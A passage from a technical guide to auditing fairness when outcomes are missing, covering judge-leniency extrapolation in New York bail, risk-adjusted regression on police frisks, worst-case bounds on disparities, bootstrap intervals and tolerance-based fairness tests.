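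The correction assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding who goes free. This could fail if strict judges demanded bail money and the fear of losing it brought people back to court. The defendants they released would then behave better partly because of bail, and the line would again be too steep. No test can fully rule this out, but some evidence supports the assumption. About 85% of released defendants in New York paid nothing and had no other conditions, and Arnold and colleagues cite two studies in which the amount of bail had no separate effect on defendants' outcomes. When they counted only unconditional release as a favourable decision, they still found a disparity of 3.2 points, out of a raw gap of 5.8.

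**Enough lenient judges.** The further the curve has to extend beyond the data, the more the answer depends on its shape. Several judges in New York had adjusted release rates above 90%. If a judge releases a share $\pi$ of a group and a share $m$ of those people commit misconduct, random assignment alone guarantees that

$$\pi m \;\le\; \mu_g \;\le\; \pi m + (1-\pi),$$

because at worst none or all of the people in jail would have committed misconduct. For judge 4 in the invented court, the range is 27.9% to 37.9%. With limits of this kind, Arnold and colleagues found that $\Delta$ for the judges was between 2 and 9 points using a release rate of 80%, and between 4 and 7 points using 90%. The conclusion that there was a disparity therefore doesn't rest on any fitted curve. Its exact size does.

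The method also needs a great many cases. Even in New York, the estimated disparity for defendants facing a violent charge was 10.7 points with a standard error of 39.7, according to the online appendix.

The obvious way to check the extrapolation is to compare several curves. Arnold and colleagues also tested it against averages they could calculate directly. They used the case files to predict misconduct for every defendant, then set aside the predictions for defendants who were not released and extrapolated from the rest across judges. The resulting estimates were close to the true averages of the predictions. The 95% interval contained the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants. But the predictions can't capture what judges saw only in court, so this test would not reveal a bend in the curve caused by that information.

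The finding that the judges' $\Delta$ is not zero is somewhat robust to a modest error in estimated mean risk. With white defendants' mean risk at 0.346, Black defendants' mean risk would have to be 0.516 for $\Delta$ to be zero. That 17-point difference is nearly twice the estimated difference.

Even if all four conditions hold, the method doesn't correct errors in the recorded outcomes. If unequal policing inflates Black defendants' recorded rearrests, the audit will probably understate $\Delta$. The researchers got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing and are the only risk that New York law directed judges to consider.

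### Judges need not rank defendants alike

Economists often use randomly assigned judges to study the effects of a decision, and they usually assume monotonicity. This means that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release, and some others. The assumption would fail if one judge was stricter about drug charges and another about missed hearings. It looks doubtful in New York, where judges with similar release rates had quite different rates of misconduct among the people they released, which suggests that some judges are better than others at spotting risk.

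The extrapolation doesn't require monotonicity. Arnold and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Let $v$ be a defendant's place in judge $j$'s own ranking, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the riskiest. The judge releases everyone up to $v=\pi_j$. Suppose the true risk at each place is $\mu + \lambda_j(v-\tfrac12)$, where a larger $\lambda_j$ means a more skilful judge. Misconduct among the people judge $j$ releases is then

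$$m_j = \mu - \tfrac12\,\lambda_j\,(1-\pi_j).$$

As $\pi_j$ approaches 1, the last term vanishes regardless of the judge's skill or the ranking. If skill is unrelated to leniency, the average of $m_j$ across judges at a given release rate lies on a straight line that reaches $\mu$ at a release rate of one. If average skill rises or falls linearly with leniency, the average of $m_j$ lies on a quadratic curve that also reaches $\mu$ at a release rate of one.

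Fitting the wrong curve can bias the estimate of $\mu$. Suppose $\mu$ is 36%, strict judges release 60% of defendants with a skill of 0.6, and lenient judges release 90% with a skill of 0.3. The defendants released by strict judges commit misconduct at a rate of 24%, and those released by lenient judges at 34.5%. A straight line through these points reaches 38% at a release rate of one, which is 2 points too high. A more flexible curve could avoid this error but would need more judges and give a less precise estimate. The possibility of such an error is one reason to distrust the small standard error of the straight-line estimate in New York.

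### Beyond bail

The method applies wherever cases are randomly assigned to decision-makers and the outcome is known for people who receive one of the two possible decisions. Arnold and colleagues mention police officers, employers, benefits examiners and medical providers as possible subjects. They later said they planned to study lending and child protection next.

The method suits child protection, where an investigator decides whether to leave a child at home or recommend foster care, and nobody learns whether a child in foster care would have suffered further abuse at home. If investigators take cases in rotation, those who rarely remove children correspond to lenient judges. Most investigated children stay at home, so the curve doesn't have to extend far beyond the data. Arnold and colleagues cite studies that use randomly assigned examiners to measure the fairness or accuracy of human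 decisions, including a 2024 study of child protection by Baron, Doyle and co-authors and one of radiologists diagnosing pneumonia.

Medical testing can be harder to audit this way. If even the most cautious doctors test only 20% of their patients for a disease, the auditor has to extend the curve from 20% to 100%, and different curves can give very different answers. A lender that automates its decisions applies one rule to everyone, so the auditor has no lenient loan officer's decisions to use. Arnold and colleagues suggest that an accidental change in policy or prices could provide the variation instead. For example, a bank that lowered its cut-off for a few months would have repayment records for people it normally rejects, although those people could differ from the applicants it still turned down.

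Without such variation, auditors can still sometimes show that an algorithm is worse than it needs to be, as Liu and colleagues prove in an October 2026 draft about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They assume that the existing algorithm was right wherever an outcome is missing. If another algorithm still makes fewer mistakes, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes really were.

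Suppose a bank's algorithm rejects 100 applicants of a certain type. Repayment records from earlier loans exist for 70 of them, of whom 60 repaid. Even if the other 30 would all have defaulted, approving the whole group would be a mistake in 40 cases, while rejecting it would be a mistake in 60. The bank would therefore make fewer mistakes by approving these applicants, whatever the other 30 would have done.

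Liu and colleagues look for an alternative that passes this test in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates. When one exists, their formula finds the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement. This could help a plaintiff who has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. But in this result they measure fairness by the raw gap in decisions, not $\Delta$, and accuracy by the share of correct yes-or-no decisions. The method also requires some recorded successes and failures for every type of file, so it doesn't cover types of applicants the bank has always turned down. The researchers are still working on software and on applications to real data.

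## Working without true outcomes or random assignment

Many auditors have only ordinary case files, with no expert who can supply the missing outcomes and no random assignment of cases. They can assume that the files contain everything relevant, estimate each person's risk from them, and then test how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Alternatively, they can assume nothing about the missing outcomes and calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the files.

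### Controlling for too little or too much

Auditors usually look for discrimination in case files with a regression that predicts the decision from group membership and other characteristics, called controls. The coefficient on group membership estimates how differently the decision-maker treats people from different groups who match on the controls, so the estimate depends on which controls the auditor chooses.

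Leaving out a relevant characteristic causes omitted-variable bias. Suppose loan officers consider payment history, which differs between groups but isn't in the data. Its effect will then show up in the coefficient on group membership, and the officers may seem to discriminate when they don't.

Researchers often respond by controlling for every recorded variable, which Jung and colleagues call a "kitchen-sink" regression. This can cause the opposite problem, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. In his example, *Griggs*, the employer required high-school diplomas that had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would compare Black and white employees with the same diploma status. It could show no gap even though the diploma requirement kept Black employees out.

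In the latest version of their study, Jung and colleagues turn this into a small model. Employees without a diploma are never promoted. For the rest, the chance of promotion equals their rank in experience, from 0 for the newest employee to 1 for the longest-serving. Experience has the same distribution among Black and white employees. If 70% of white and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, the average chance of promotion is 0.5 × 70% = 35% for white employees and 0.5 × 30% = 15% for Black employees. A regression that controls only for experience shows this 20-point gap. Adding diplomas and their interaction with experience reduces the gap to zero, even though the second regression describes the employer's decisions perfectly.

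The kitchen-sink regression is better suited to claims of disparate treatment, which concern whether race itself influenced the decision. For disparate impact, the auditor has to separate justified controls from unjustified ones, and most characteristics are a bit of both. A postcode can stand in for race, but it may also help to predict whether someone will repay a loan. Even a diploma probably helps a little to predict job performance. Ayres suggested keeping such controls in the regression but capping their coefficients at a justifiable size, though that size is difficult to determine and defend.

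### Risk-adjusted regression

Jung and colleagues' solution, risk-adjusted regression, counts each characteristic only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. The method has three steps.

1. Train a model on the people whose outcomes are known, using every recorded characteristic, and use it to estimate everyone's risk.
2. Regress the decision on group membership and estimated risk, with no other controls.
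3. Test how much the result could change if the estimated risks are wrong.

If $\hat R$ is estimated risk, the regression in the second step is

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G, \hat R) = \beta_G + \beta_R\,\hat R,$$

and $\beta_B - \beta_A$ estimates the gap in decision rates between people from groups B and A at the same risk. The 2019 version of the study used a logistic regression instead, which expresses the gap as a ratio of odds.

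A postcode can now affect the comparison only by changing someone's estimated risk. In *Griggs*, a diploma that did not predict performance would leave the estimates unchanged, so the regression would show the full effect of the requirement. The risk model can also include group membership, because a model that leaves it out may misestimate risk for some groups, as COMPAS did for women.

The first step depends on ignorability, since the model learns only from people whose outcomes the decision revealed. The second step assumes that risk is the only legitimate reason for treating people differently. If there are other legitimate reasons, the auditor can add them as controls. For example, the police might reasonably care more about finding a weapon near a school. But each control may bring back some included-variable bias, so the auditor needs a specific justification for adding it.

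### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police officers between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that the person is armed may also frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. Frisks suit this method because they have one legal purpose, the officer's safety, and a well-measured outcome, whether the officer found a weapon. Officers also filled in a standard form for every stop, recording the time and place, the suspected crime, the person's age, sex and race, and the reasons for suspicion.

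The researchers trained a risk model on people frisked in 2008 and 2009, then used it to estimate the risk that each person stopped in 2010 and 2011 was carrying a weapon. The table shows the odds of being frisked relative to white pedestrians, as reported in the 2019 version.

| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
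| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. For a white pedestrian with a 44% chance of being frisked, doubling the odds would raise the chance to 61%.

Adjusting for risk made the gap larger because the white pedestrians had a higher average estimated risk of being armed (2.7%) than the Black (1.5%) or Hispanic (1.7%) pedestrians. If officers had responded only to risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians most often.

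The kitchen-sink regression hides most of this disparity. It controls for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but which poorly predict who has a weapon. If officers frisk people for furtive movements, the regression counts the resulting racial gap as explained. In risk-adjusted regression, furtive movements have almost no effect because they hardly change the estimated risk.

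To check that the difference between the methods was not an accident of the data, the researchers generated ten million artificial stops based on the real ones. The simulated officers did not use race, but they reacted to the recorded characteristics much as real officers had. At equal risk, the true odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians. In a sample of 100,000 stops, risk-adjusted regression gave almost exactly these ratios, while the kitchen-sink regression gave about the same frisk rates for all three groups. Jung and colleagues later repeated the check on 100 artificial datasets, using the linear regression. The estimates were very close to the true values, though sometimes slightly too high or too low.

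These simulations test whether the regression works when the auditor has all the information the officers used. Real officers also heard how people answered their questions and saw how they behaved, and a form records only some of that. The risk model's predictions matched how often frisks turned up weapons across age groups, sexes, races and locations, but this check too covers only people whom officers chose to frisk.

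### A hidden yes/no factor

To account for hidden information, the 2019 version assumes that each person either has or lacks one unrecorded characteristic, such as giving suspicious answers. This characteristic affects both the chance of being frisked and the chance of carrying a weapon. If the auditor knew who had it, ignorability would hold.

Suppose the forms for 6,000 stopped pedestrians are identical, but half of the pedestrians gave suspicious answers. The odds of being frisked and the odds of carrying a weapon are both three times as high for that half as for the others.

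| | Ordinary answers | Suspicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Frisks | 1,200 (40%) | 2,000 (67%) |
| Share carrying a weapon | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Officers find about 71 weapons in 3,200 frisks, a rate of 2.2%. The risk model assigns a 2.2% risk to everyone with this form, but among the 2,800 people not frisked, only 1.7% are armed.

An auditor sees only the totals of 6,000 stops, 3,200 frisks and 71 weapons, and so has to assume three numbers: how common the hidden factor is, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds of finding a weapon. Given these assumptions, only one frisk rate (40% here) and one weapon rate (1.0%) for people without the factor match the totals. Together, these numbers determine the risk and the chance of a frisk for people with and without the factor. The auditor then enters every stop in the data twice, once with the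 factor and once without, weights the two copies by their probabilities, and runs the regression again.

The true values of the three numbers are unknown, so Jung and colleagues tried a wide range and recorded the smallest and largest disparities. They let the factor range from rare to universal, let its frequency differ by race, and let it raise the odds of being frisked and the odds of being armed by up to threefold each. They assumed that officers respond rationally to what they see, so they excluded factors that make a person more likely to be frisked but less likely to be armed.

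They chose the threefold limit using the artificial stops, for which they knew the true disparity. They deleted 20 yes/no items from the forms, including "fits description" and "changing direction at sight of officer". Because such items are the legal basis for a stop, deleting them was meant to simulate severe hidden information. With a threefold limit, the method's range easily contained the true disparity. Under the same limit, Black and Hispanic pedestrians in the real stops were still more likely to be frisked than white pedestrians of equal risk, with or without controls for location.

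The deletion test is less demanding than it sounds, because removing the 20 items barely changed the estimated disparity. Even a narrow range might therefore have contained the true disparity. The researchers explain that a hidden factor has a large effect only if it is common and is related to all of race, risk and the frisk decision. For example, "furtive movements" had little to do with risk, and "suspicious object" was predictive but rare. This is a reason to expect most hidden factors to change the estimate little, but it doesn't rule out that what officers saw and didn't record was more informative than what they recorded.

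### Error in the estimated risks

The hidden-factor method assumes that the estimated risks are accurate for the people officers frisked. They could be wrong for other reasons, such as too little data or a model that misses important patterns. For the linear regression, a simple identity shows how any such error affects the result. If $\bar R_g$ is the average estimated risk in group $g$, then

$$\beta_B - \beta_W = \text{raw gap} - \beta_R\,(\bar R_B - \bar R_W),$$

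where the raw gap is group B's frisk rate minus group W's. Error can enter through the slope $\beta_R$, which is how steeply frisk rates rise with risk, or through the difference in average risk.

Random noise in individual risk estimates usually makes the slope on risk too flat, so the regression adjusts for only part of the difference in risk. In New York this would make the disparity look too small, because full adjustment widens it. Errors that differ by race can make the disparity look either too large or too small.

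Black pedestrians were frisked at a rate 13 percentage points higher than white pedestrians, and their estimated average risk was 1.2 points lower. If the frisk rate rose by 2 points for each extra point of risk, the adjusted gap would be 13 + 2 × 1.2 = 15.4 points. For the gap to disappear at that slope, Black pedestrians would have to be 6.5 points riskier than white pedestrians, but the estimated average risk is below 3% in every group. Officers responded only weakly to risk, frisking even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. But the true slope could be steeper than the estimated one, so a proper test has to let the slope and the average risks vary together.

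The latest version of the study replaces the hidden factor with a test of this kind. Jung and colleagues assume only that the true and estimated risks differ by no more than $\varepsilon$ on average:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big|R_i - \hat R_i\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

They then look for the smallest and largest disparities that any such set of true risks could produce. They can use the records to rule out some sets, because the average risk of the people frisked in each group should match the share of them who had a weapon. The averages for people who were not frisked are unknown, so they try a grid of values in steps of 0.05 points.

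At each point on the grid, the raw gap and the groups' average risks are fixed, and the slope depends only on how spread out the risks are. The method minimizes the spread by raising the lowest risks and lowering the highest ones until it has used up $\varepsilon$, and maximizes it by pushing risks outwards, towards 0 and 1. One of these extremes gives the smallest disparity for that grid point and the other gives the largest. The search takes a few seconds per run on ordinary hardware, even with more than a million stops. *rar* (Gaebler, 2024) is a package for the statistics program R that implements the method. Its *sens* function can also add bootstrapped confidence intervals, and it lets the auditor set upper and lower limits on each person's risk.

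Many older methods limit the error for every individual, usually as an odds ratio. A few people with an estimated risk near zero may in fact be carrying a weapon, so the limit has to be very loose to hold for everyone, and the resulting range is too wide to be useful. A limit on the average error avoids this problem and is easier to explain to a judge or a police chief.

As a benchmark, Jung and colleagues used the average error from a simulation of severe hidden information, which was 0.7 percentage points, or more than 40% of the overall risk of 1.7%. They also split the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial make-up of the people stopped, since officers in different places might have good reasons for different policies. The estimated disparities were similar in all three sets, but less robust than the citywide result. In the precincts where at least 97% of the people stopped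 were not white, an error of 0.7 points could reverse the sign of the disparity or hide a true disparity about ten times as large as the estimate.

Even this test assumes that the weapon records are accurate. If officers frisked white pedestrians less thoroughly and missed more of their weapons, the recorded share would understate white pedestrians' risk. The test considers only possibilities that match the recorded share, so it would exclude the true one.

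### Worst-case bounds

An auditor doesn't need a risk model to measure $\Delta$, which Arnold and colleagues define as the gap between groups among people with the same true outcome. In an audit of judges, the only unknowns are the misconduct rates that detained defendants in each group would have had if released. These rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the auditor can calculate $\Delta$ for every possible combination.

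Take the court that releases 80% of group W and 70% of group B, where 25% and 30% of the released commit misconduct. Let $u_W$ and $u_B$ be the unseen rates among the detained. The groups' mean outcomes are then

$$\mu_W = 0.20 + 0.20\,u_W \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_B = 0.21 + 0.30\,u_B,$$

and the release rates are as follows.

| | Group W | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate where $Y^*=0$ | $0.60/(0.80 - 0.20\,u_W)$ | $0.49/(0.79 - 0.30\,u_B)$ |
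| Release rate where $Y^*=1$ | $0.20/(0.20 + 0.20\,u_W)$ | $0.21/(0.21 + 0.30\,u_B)$ |

The next table gives $\Delta$, in percentage points, for 25 combinations.

| | $u_B=0$ | $u_B=0.25$ | $u_B=0.5$ | $u_B=0.75$ | $u_B=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$u_W=0$** | 10.3 | 11.3 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| **$u_W=0.25$** | 9.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| **$u_W=0.5$** | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 6.1 | **1.8** |
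| **$u_W=0.75$** | 9.8 | 11.0 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| **$u_W=1$** | 11.1 | **12.6** | 11.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

A finer grid confirms that $\Delta$ lies between about 1.8 and 12.6 points. The lowest value is at $u_W=0.47$ and $u_B=1$, and the highest at $u_W=1$ and $u_B=0.24$.

An auditor who tried only the four corners of the table would report a range of 4.0 to 11.1 points, which is too narrow. The corners miss the extremes because the part of the raw gap that misconduct explains is the product of the judges' selectivity and the difference in misconduct rates between groups. Suppose everyone detained in group B would commit misconduct. Lowering $u_W$ from 1 widens the difference between the groups, so misconduct explains more of the gap. But it also means the judges detained more people from group W who would not have committed misconduct, which makes the judges less selective and reduces the part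 explained. The product is largest at a value of $u_W$ between 0 and 1. A grid with steps of one percentage point has 10,201 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly.

This court's judges therefore favour group W whatever the detained defendants would have done if released, provided the recorded outcomes are correct and the sample is large. With only 1,000 defendants in each group, the raw gap alone has a standard error of 1.9 points, so an auditor couldn't be confident that the lower limit is above zero. The auditor can estimate how much the limits vary by chance by repeating the search on bootstrap samples of the files.

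The two gaps that make up $\Delta$ are far less certain. Among harmless defendants, the gap could be anywhere from 25 points in favour of group B to 38 points in favour of group W. Among those who would commit misconduct, it could be anywhere from 50 points in favour of B to 59 in favour of W. These extremes largely cancel out in the average, because the same detained defendants can't be counted as both harmless and dangerous. Calculating limits for each gap separately and then averaging them ignores this constraint, and gives a much wider range than the records allow.

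In other courts, the records may not show even the direction of the disparity. In the court used to introduce missing outcomes, judges released 80% of group A and 60% of group B. Of those released, 10% in group A and 40% in group B committed misconduct. With these records, $\Delta$ could be anywhere from −4.9 to 25.9 points. This time the highest value is at a corner, where no detained person in either group would have committed misconduct, but the lowest value is not at a corner.

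An audit of an algorithm has four unknown rates instead of two, because the auditor must divide the detained defendants in each group into those the algorithm would have released and those it would also have detained. In the court with groups W and B, $\Delta$ for the algorithm is between 1.7 and 14.3 points.

### Limiting the unseen risk

The worst cases are usually far-fetched. For $\Delta$ to be 1.8 points, every detained defendant in group B would have to commit misconduct if released, while fewer than half of those in group W would. An auditor with a good argument for limiting the unseen rates can exclude such cases. The table shows how several assumptions affect the range for the judges.

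| Misconduct rate among the detained | Lowest $\Delta$ | Highest $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| At least as high as among the released in the same group | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Between 40% and 80% in each group | 5.4 | 10.7 |
| Between 40% and 80%, and no more than 10 points apart | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Between 40% and 60% in each group | 7.9 | 9.8 |

The assumption on the second line is the easiest to defend, since it requires only that judges don't detain safer people than they release. But it barely narrows the range here, because it sets no upper limit on the share of detained defendants who are dangerous, and both extremes of the range involve a group in which all of them are. Most of the narrowing comes from adding an upper limit. The 40% in the lower rows is the risk model's prediction for detained defendants, so using it as a minimum assumes that what judges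 learned in court made them better at picking out risky people.

Auditors can also set limits for each type of file instead of for a whole group. Rambachan and colleagues do this by restricting how much the risk of people who were not selected can differ from that of people with the same characteristics who were:

$$\delta_{\text{low}}(x) \le \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=0, X=x) - \Pr(Y^*=1 \mid D=1, X=x) \le \delta_{\text{high}}(x).$$

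Ignorability is the special case in which both limits are zero. Suppose judges detain 40% of defendants with a certain file, and 20% of those they release commit misconduct. If the detained could be 0 to 30 percentage points riskier than the released, the average risk for all defendants with that file is between 20% and 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 32%.

Such limits can come from other data. A bank may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another credit product. A hospital that did not test a patient for a heart attack may have records of the patient's later health. These proxies are available for people whether or not they were selected, and if the auditor can say how closely the proxies track the true outcome, they can be used to derive values for $\delta_{\text{low}}$ and $\delta_{\text{high}}$. Random assignment of decision-makers can also provide limits, which helps when even the most lenient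 decision-maker selects too few people for a reliable extrapolation.

In many causal inference methods, the researcher instead limits how strongly hidden information could have affected the decision, as the threefold limit on frisks does in part. Rambachan and colleagues think this is often harder to judge than a limit on outcomes. For example, an analyst who understands a bank's rules may know little about why applicants turn down its offers. Auditors who prefer limits of this kind can translate them into limits on outcomes and use the same calculations.

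For an algorithm's average error, the calculation is simple, because the missing outcomes enter it only as a sum. The rates that fairness audits compare are harder, since missing outcomes appear in both the numerator and the denominator. The favourable rate among people with $Y^*=1$ is $\rho_g/\mu_g$, for example. In group W, the algorithm recommended release for 100 of the detained defendants and detention for the other 100. With no limits on the unseen risk, the rate is highest if all of the first 100 would commit misconduct and none of the others would:

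$$\frac{0.14 + 0.10}{0.20 + 0.10} = 80\%.$$

It is lowest in the reverse case, at 0.14/0.30, or 47%. When the limits vary from file to file, the extremes are less obvious, so Rambachan and colleagues find them by solving an optimisation problem. They prove that their estimates approach the true limits quickly as the sample grows, even when the auditor uses machine learning to estimate each file's selection and outcome rates.

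In the Australian loan data, changing the assumption about hidden information substantially affected which applicants the models rated as low or high risk. Hidden information can therefore affect who gets a loan as well as the result of an audit. A cautious lender can base its decisions on the limits, and the paper proves that such a rule comes close to the best possible result in the worst case.

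An auditor who can't defend any particular limit can report the breakdown level, the point at which the conclusion would change, as Rambachan and colleagues did with the loan data. In the court with release rates of 80% and 60%, suppose detained defendants are at least as risky as released defendants from their own group. $\Delta$ is then above zero if the detained are less than 50 percentage points riskier in each group. At 50 points, $\Delta$ could be zero, with misconduct rates among the detained of 60% in group A and 90% in group B.

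## Checking and reporting the result

Before anyone relies on an estimate of the true disparity, $\Delta$, the auditor should run five checks that can reveal many of the errors described so far.

| Check | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration by group and decision | For some combination of group and decision, the average prediction differs from the share of people with $Y^*=1$ | The decision depended on something the predictor lacks, or the predictor fits one group badly | Add the missing input, or correct the estimate with a random sample of true outcomes |
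| Results with and without group membership in the predictor | $\Delta$ changes noticeably | The same file implies different risks in different groups | Keep group membership in, and find out whether one group's records are less complete |
| Stability across models and cut-offs | $\Delta$ changes sign, or changes by more than its standard error | Too few known outcomes, or information lost by turning probabilities into yes/no labels | Use probabilities, get more outcomes, and report all the results |
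| Overlap between selected and unselected cases | Some types of file almost never lead to selection | Decision-makers reject nearly everyone of that type | Exclude those files and say so, or use worst-case bounds for them |
| Agreement between corrected and uncorrected estimates | $\Delta$, or either of the gaps it averages, differs by more than chance would explain | Prediction errors are related to group or decision | Report the corrected estimate, and use the calibration check to locate the error |

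The calibration check tests the zero-residual condition directly. If the residual averages zero for every combination of group and decision, the plug-in estimate is correct. Pooling the combinations can hide a large error in one of them. In the audit of posts in dialects A and B, predictions for the 800 labelled posts averaged 31.5%, and experts found that 34.5% broke the rules, a difference of 3 points. But among the dialect B posts that the software would leave up, predictions averaged 17%, and experts found that 27% broke the rules.

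This check requires true outcomes for people on both sides of the decision. A bail audit has them only for released defendants, so a model can pass and still be wrong about everyone in jail. Checking fairness only on the predictions is even less reliable. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) reports experiments in which a system distributed benefits under a fairness constraint based on predicted outcomes. About a third of the original disparity in actual benefits remained, and more data would not have removed it.

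Changing the cut-off is a quick way to check how much the measured gap depends on it. In the pending-charge example, where the true disparity is 15.6 points, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a measured gap of zero, while a cut-off of 0.75 classifies everyone as harmless and gives the full raw gap of 20 points.

The auditor can check overlap by counting the selected people with each type of file. Suppose 500 defendants have a certain kind of record, and judges released only 10 of them, 3 of whom committed misconduct. The predictor would apply a rate of about 30% to the other 490, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from 7% to 65%. A flexible model may make this uncertainty hard to see because it also uses data from defendants with different records.

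Agreement between corrected and uncorrected estimates is reassuring only if they don't rest on the same assumption, such as ignorability. The auditor should also compare the gaps at $Y^*=0$ and $Y^*=1$, because errors in them can cancel out in $\Delta$.

### Uncertainty from fitting the predictor

A predictor trained on a different sample would give different predictions. An interval computed as if the predictions were fixed leaves out this variation and can be far too narrow.

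Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, and its predictor uses only one input, whether a post contains a flagged word. Experts label 400 posts at random. Of the 240 without the word, 48 break the rules (20%), and of the 160 with it, 112 do (70%). If 6,000 of all the posts lack the word and 4,000 contain it, the average prediction is 40%. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.245, so an auditor who treated them as data would calculate a standard error of $0.245/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or about 0.2 points. But the 20% and 70% are estimates too, and their contribution to the standard error is

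$$\sqrt{0.6^2 \times \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{240} + 0.4^2 \times \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{160}} \approx 0.021.$$

The correct 95% interval is therefore about 36% to 44%, not 39.5% to 40.5%. With a million posts and the same 400 labels, the incorrect interval would shrink to almost zero width, while the correct one would hardly change.

For more complicated predictors there may be no simple formula, but the bootstrap can include this uncertainty.

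1. Draw a new sample with replacement from the labelled cases and another from the unlabelled ones, each as large as the original. If the experts labelled a fixed number of cases in each group, redraw within each group. If the same person appears in several cases, redraw people instead of cases.
2. Refit the predictor to the new labelled sample, repeating every choice that depended on the data, such as which inputs to include.
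3. Predict the missing outcomes in the new sample and recalculate $\Delta$, including any correction.
4. Repeat these steps about 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

Refitting has to include choosing the model again. *marp* (2026), a paper about software for modelling the times between repeated events, refits all the candidate models and selects one in every resample.

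The audited algorithm should normally stay the same in every resample, because the audit is about the algorithm in use. Retraining it each time would instead assess the algorithms that the same developer might have produced from other data. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) makes this distinction for measures of a model's accuracy and recommends stating whether an interval describes one fixed model or the models that retraining might produce.

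*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) shows that when a decision tree makes predictions for the cases it was trained on, the usual standard error can be much too small, and that the problem grows with the tree's complexity. Cross-fitting, in which each case gets its prediction from a model trained on other cases, fixed this. However, if the auditor cross-fits within a bootstrap sample, which contains copies of the same case, a random split can put one copy in the training data and another in the test data. *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference* (2025) reports a simulation with 1,000 cases in which this made a badly overfitted model seem better than the correct one. The auditor can avoid the problem by keeping all copies of a case in the same part of the split.

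The auditor does not need to refit the predictor if it was trained on separate data and the auditor corrects for its errors using a fresh random sample of true outcomes, because the correction measures that particular predictor's error.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) separates estimation error, which comes from inferring quantities from data, from specification error, which remains regardless of the data because the auditor's model of a fair process is wrong. The bootstrap measures only estimation error. If judges acted on information missing from the files, the bootstrap will give a narrow interval around an incorrect estimate.

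### Zero disparity or tolerable disparity

Many audits test whether the disparity is exactly zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives a model a "certificate of fairness" if the confidence interval for the disparity contains zero. This makes small audits easy to pass, since an interval based on little data is wide and will probably contain zero. A very large audit, however, will fail almost any real system over a trivial gap.

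An auditor can instead choose the largest acceptable disparity in advance and compare the whole interval with it. The next table shows this comparison for four invented audits, with a tolerance of 2 points in either direction.

| Estimated $\Delta$ | Standard error | 95% interval | Is it zero? | Is it more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 | Possibly | Unclear |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.4 | No | No |
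| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.7 to 3.3 | No | Unclear |
| 6.0 | 1.1 | 3.8 to 8.2 | No | Yes |

A test of whether the disparity is zero would pass the audit on the first line and fail the one on the second, even though only the second audit shows that its disparity is small.

*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops tests of whether a disparity in a direction chosen beforehand exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon_0$. One test is for certifying a violation, where a false accusation would be a serious error. It finds how unequally the auditor would have to weight the cases to bring the measured disparity down to $\epsilon_0$. If the weights must be very unequal, the data are hard to reconcile with an acceptable disparity. The test allows a 5% chance of a false accusation when the true disparity is exactly $\epsilon_0$, the largest acceptable disparity. For smaller disparities, the chance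 falls towards zero as the sample grows.

Two other tests are for screening, where missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm. One simulation had 1,000 people in 26 groups, half of which exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation. The more sensitive screening test found 58% of the violations, while the certification test found 19%. However, about 16% of the screening test's flags were false, compared with 4% of the certification test's. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the same screening test flagged at least one group in 90% of audits. A flag from such a test is therefore only a reason to investigate further.

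The choice of tolerance can decide the result. Tang, Xie and Zhu applied their certification test to 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had rated as high-risk. The Black defendants reoffended more often, and the 90% lower limit for the difference was 2.5 points. The test finds a violation if the tolerance is 1 point but not if it is 3. Auditors should therefore choose and justify the tolerance before seeing the estimate.

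These tests treat the recorded outcomes as true. An auditor who relies on predictions can compare the tolerance with a bootstrap interval for the corrected estimate. If the data give only a range for $\Delta$, the auditor can conclude that the disparity exceeds the tolerance only if the whole range is above it. In the court example, $\Delta$ was between 1.8 and 12.6 points, whatever the detained defendants would have done. Leaving sampling error aside, the disparity exceeds a tolerance of 1 point, but the auditor can't tell from the records whether it exceeds 5.

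### What limited access does to the estimate

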